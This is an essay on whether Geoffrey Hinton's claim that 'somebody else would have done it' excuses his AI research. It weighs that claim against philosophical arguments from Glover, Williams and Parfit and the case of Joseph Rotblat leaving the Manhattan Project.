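The 19,800 is chosen to match Hinton's figure. With 100 researchers the average wait is 198 weeks, and with 99 it is 200, so losing any one of them adds exactly two weeks to it. The results differ widely when more of them leave.

| Researchers removed | Delay if effects add | Delay if researchers can replace one another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
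| 50 | 100 weeks | 198 weeks |
| 90 | 180 weeks | 1,782 weeks (about 34 years) |
| 100 | 200 weeks | no breakthrough until somebody new starts looking |

Both columns begin with the same two weeks. The individual figure in the last column is small because 99 other people are still looking, and it doesn't measure what would happen if they stopped too. Real researchers are not independent or equally able, and AI needed many breakthroughs, so the 34 years is only an illustration.

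Adding up each person's counterfactual impact can also overstate the total. AlexNet may have needed Sutskever's insistence, Krizhevsky's programming and Hinton's laboratory. If it would have failed with any one of these missing, and if it brought the field forward by a year, then each man's counterfactual impact is one year. The three impacts add up to three years, although together the men brought the field forward by only one.

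The example of the 100 researchers better fits the few who stayed with neural networks in the early 2000s. If any one of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had given up then, the other two would probably have carried on. If all three had given up, along with Schmidhuber and the handful of other groups still working on the approach, the graphics chips would still have arrived, but far fewer people would have known what to do with them.

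## Does "somebody else would have done it" excuse the person who did it?

Hinton consoles himself with a version of the replaceability argument. In full it goes like this:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things turn out worse than they otherwise would have.
2. If Hinton had not done his research, somebody else would have done the same research, just as soon and no more carefully.
3. So Hinton's research did not make things turn out worse.
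4. So it was not wrong.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The claim that AI would have arrived "just as soon" without Hinton is doubtful if he brought it forward by months or years, although an earlier arrival does harm only if people would have used the extra time to prepare. But someone could accept his estimate of a week or two and still think he has no excuse, because an act might be wrong even when it makes no difference.

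Hinton has said he consoles himself with "the normal excuse", but the argument is stronger than an excuse. A driver who blames a crash on an icy road admits that the crash was bad and asks for less blame. If the replaceability argument works, there is nothing to blame Hinton for, and it is odd that he needs consoling. He also hasn't always followed this reasoning. He left Carnegie Mellon because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, though he could have told himself that another researcher would take it.

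### Bandits and beans

The classic discussion is *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to have the programme, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover worries that this argument would excuse almost anything, because someone is always willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer. Hardly anyone would accept it from a torturer, yet Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

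Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, which he thinks he can refute. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes just one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. The villagers go as hungry as before, but none of them would notice the amount any one bandit took. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, here one hundredth, even if that share is unnoticeable by itself.

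If AI turns out badly and Hinton sped it up by two weeks, he therefore contributed a small share of an enormous harm. But this doesn't answer the claim that he was replaceable. If a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who stays home doesn't save the villagers any beans.

People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone behaved like that. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply achieves little because the question has to include the relevant facts. It then becomes what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, as the scientist originally claimed.

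Glover gives more weight to side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. A refusal on principle also makes weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, whereas a candidate who fails to get the job will only complain about the lack of jobs. And someone who refuses can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Hinton's departure from Google illustrates this, because very few people could give his warning, even though Google could find others to do his research.

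Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have better reasons to take the job than to refuse it.

### George and the keen rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams had already described such a scientist, George, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without those scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously. The older chemist made the offer partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

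Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on happiness, think George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably be developed more slowly. George has a stronger case than Hinton because he would improve matters, whereas Hinton claims only that his work made no difference.

Williams nevertheless thinks this answer is wrong, because it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". A utilitarian holds George as responsible for what the rival will do if George refuses as for what George does himself. So George has to make weapons because his rival is eager to make them. Williams finds it absurd to expect a man to drop the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that efficient. He calls the demand an attack on the man's integrity.

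The consequentialist can reply that George is putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's safety. If the rival's extra zeal leads to a weapon that kills thousands, the victims are no better off because George had no part in it. Glover makes this point with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a burning lake with an onion, because she once gave an onion to a beggar. Other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover also thinks people confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire someone who can't bring himself to do such work and still think he chose wrongly.

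The reply is strong if the rival is worse and the stakes are high. Williams tells us that the rival is worse, but in real life the person estimating how badly the rival would behave is usually the one who wants the job.

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people do good through their careers, retracted some of its early advice. It had sometimes suggested that people should simply compare themselves with whoever would take the job instead, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It later apologised for presenting "a misleadingly simple view" and for taking too long to correct it.

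According to 80,000 Hours, the main problem with the replaceability argument is that it shows a person's real impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. Even half of a large harm is still large. Sometimes an employer can't find anyone else at the same salary. The person hired was usually the best candidate, and the runner-up does something else, with effects that are hard to trace. 80,000 Hours adds that most non-consequentialist theories forbid harming people even if they would come to harm anyway, so it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

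The point about the best candidate is a problem for Hinton, because the better he was at his work, the harder he would have been to replace. He avoids this problem by being modest about his achievements, which is consistent with saying that somebody else would have done the work.

George also differs from Hinton in that he hated the research. Hinton had built his life around neural networks, so his integrity gave him no reason to stop, and he has more in common with the keen rival in the story than with George. But if Williams is right, Hinton can't treat the work as any less his own just because others would have done it.

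### What people do together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, offers a way to reject the excuse while still caring about consequences. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act is wrong only because of the difference it makes, neither did wrong by killing him, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it made no difference by itself.

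This fits Hinton better than it fits Glover's weapons scientist, whose rival hasn't done anything yet, because most of the people who might have replaced Hinton were already doing the research. Sun quotes him as insisting that "a large number of people working together" developed AI, and that stories crediting one person are nearly always nonsense in science. That is a fair point about credit, but if AI ends in disaster, it would also make him one of a group that caused the disaster together. In the example of the 100 researchers, each could say that the group would have needed only two more weeks without him, but together they would still have produced the breakthrough.

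Parfit's principle doesn't determine how much blame each person deserves. It also doesn't make a group guilty of harm that its members could not have foreseen.

### The physicist who left

When the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, his first reflex was to put it out of his mind. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice", he wrote in a passage that The Independent quotes. He came to think that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build it. This was a better reason than Hinton's, because Rotblat was worried about an enemy who would do far more harm with the weapon, while Hinton has in mind colleagues who would have done much the same research.

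Rotblat's *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) describes how he lost that reason. At dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up on their own bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His former colleagues tested a bomb the following July.

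If an act matters only through the difference it makes, Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project looks pointless, since the project succeeded without him. He couldn't set an example either. Intelligence officers suspected him of spying, and their chief conceded that the evidence was worthless but still insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving secret. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the story apparently did not become public until 1985 and is more complicated than the usual tale of a scientist leaving out of strong conviction.

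After leaving the bomb project, Rotblat moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear danger. A consequentialist can count all of this in favour of his leaving. But leaving seems to have been right even without these later effects, because his only reason for building the bomb no longer applied.

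Other scientists had joined for the same reason and stayed. Rotblat says the explanation he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Someone who sincerely justifies the work by saying that an enemy will otherwise get there first should stop when that is no longer true. These scientists carried on, so either they had other reasons from the start or they found new ones. Rotblat didn't claim to be better than they were, and forty years later he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again.

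### "Too sweet"

Curiosity was also the reason Hinton gave in 2015, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did his research. They were talking after a conference at the Royal Society in London, and Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of losing control of AI. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian heard the exchange and reported it in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

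Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton doubted it, and said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. The only exception he offered was a baby and its mother, an example he would use again with Zhao ten years later.

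These remarks are a problem for Hinton's other defence, that he "wasn't very aware of the risks". That defence is separate from the replaceability argument, because whether he knew the risks doesn't determine whether someone else would have done the work. In 2015 he was aware of both misuse and loss of control, but he didn't know how soon they might matter.

Ignorance is a good defence for Hinton's work in 1986, when his network was learning family trees, and probably for AlexNet, but a poor one for his years at Google after he talked to Bostrom. He could say that a danger 55 years away left plenty of time to deal with it, which was reasonable if he believed that estimate. It would also be unfair to base too much on a few remarks at the end of a conference, especially since another scientist called everyone to drinks before he could say more. But the remarks match the Oppenheimer line he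 used to give when people asked him about dangerous research.

Bengio also thought the danger was far off, but he judges himself more harshly. In his view, not having thought about a risk is no excuse for someone who could have done so but found it more comfortable not to. By that standard, Hinton has more to answer for after 2015, because he had expressed much the same worry himself that year, while Bengio set aside a warning in a book he read around 2019.

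### Sadness without guilt

In January 2026 Hinton said he was very sad to have put his life into AI, and he has also said he doesn't feel guilty. Williams described a feeling that makes sense of both, which he called agent-regret. In his 1976 essay "Moral Luck", a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, even a passenger sitting next to him, because he is the one who killed the child. Other people will try to persuade him that he wasn't to blame, and they are right to. But if he agreed too easily, and felt no worse than the passenger, they would start to have doubts about him.

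A lorry driver who hit a child would find little comfort in hearing that a second lorry close behind would have hit the child anyway. Similarly, Hinton can believe that AI would have arrived without him and still be sad that he helped create it.

Hinton's case differs from the driver's because the child is dead, while the catastrophe Hinton fears may never happen. The driver was also paying attention to the road. If he had seen the child and kept going because he was enjoying the drive, he ought to feel guilty. Hinton is somewhere between these two drivers, since he saw a danger but thought it was half a century away.

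### What the excuse is worth now

Someone who joins a leading AI company today may well be easier to replace than Hinton was in 1990, when few people wanted to work on neural networks. But the same person can't claim to be unaware of the risks. Knowing about a danger doesn't make anyone harder to replace. It does mean that one has to be surer of the replacement. Let H be the harm that a person's work would do if nobody else would have done it, and p the chance that somebody else would have done the same work just as soon and no more carefully. If we assume that the work does no extra harm when such a replacement exists, then roughly:

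expected harm = (1 − p) × H

If p is 95%, a twentieth of H remains. That hardly matters if H is small, but it matters a great deal if H is a noticeable part of the 10% to 20% chance of extinction that Hinton talks about. Constantin reports that Hinton defended this figure in October 2026 by saying that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Having other drivers available would not make that risk more acceptable to the passengers.

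The excuse is weaker still if an agreement could bind everyone. People who say that somebody else would do it assume that others' choices are fixed, although the others may be saying the same about them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if two companies race to build superintelligence, 19% if only one goes ahead and 2% if neither does. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, but an agreement that both stop would reduce it by 18.

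Williams saw that utilitarians are especially prone to this trap. A utilitarian will always take the least bad step that prevents something worse, and an opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes until both have done something terrible, for reasons that seemed good at every stage. One way out he mentions is an enforceable agreement with a heavy penalty for breaking it. He also thinks people need a settled reluctance to strike first, even when holding back might turn out badly.

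A company that stops alone might achieve more than my invented figures allow, because its decision can influence the next company's. Glover calls such processes spirals. For example, a small party that wins a few more votes looks more electable, and so wins more. But nobody can say in advance how many votes, or how many cautious companies, it takes to start a spiral.

In 2023, Hinton didn't think anyone could stop the race. Daniel (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that Hinton called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't". He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. He had just given Metz the same excuse, but about scientists rather than countries. He may have been right about China, but that is at least as good a reason to seek an agreement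 with China as to carry on.

On 13 October 2026, Hinton and Bengio signed the open letter calling for a global containment body. According to Constantin, the body would set containment standards for AI models that can hack, and would record containment failures. This is much less than a pause, and Hinton still doesn't expect AI development to stop. In an interview published a week earlier, he said that some companies and countries would be willing to slow down and others would not, according to *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. He compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. He wanted AI developers to have to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies do, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. He gave an A to a proposal for pacing the most advanced AI from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,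 and an A+ to Amodei's courage in making it publicly.

Hinton's view of what other people will do has therefore changed less than his response to it. In 2023 he took the likelihood that others would carry on as a reason not to stop, and in 2026 he wants rules that apply to them as well. The letter is only a request, though, and a body that sets standards and records failures could not by itself stop a government that ignored its standards. Until something can, researchers will often be right that somebody else would do their work. Hinton's signature would be much harder to replace. Glover thought that most people's refusals attract little notice, but he made an exception for someone like Bertrand Russell, and Hinton is now well enough known to be another.
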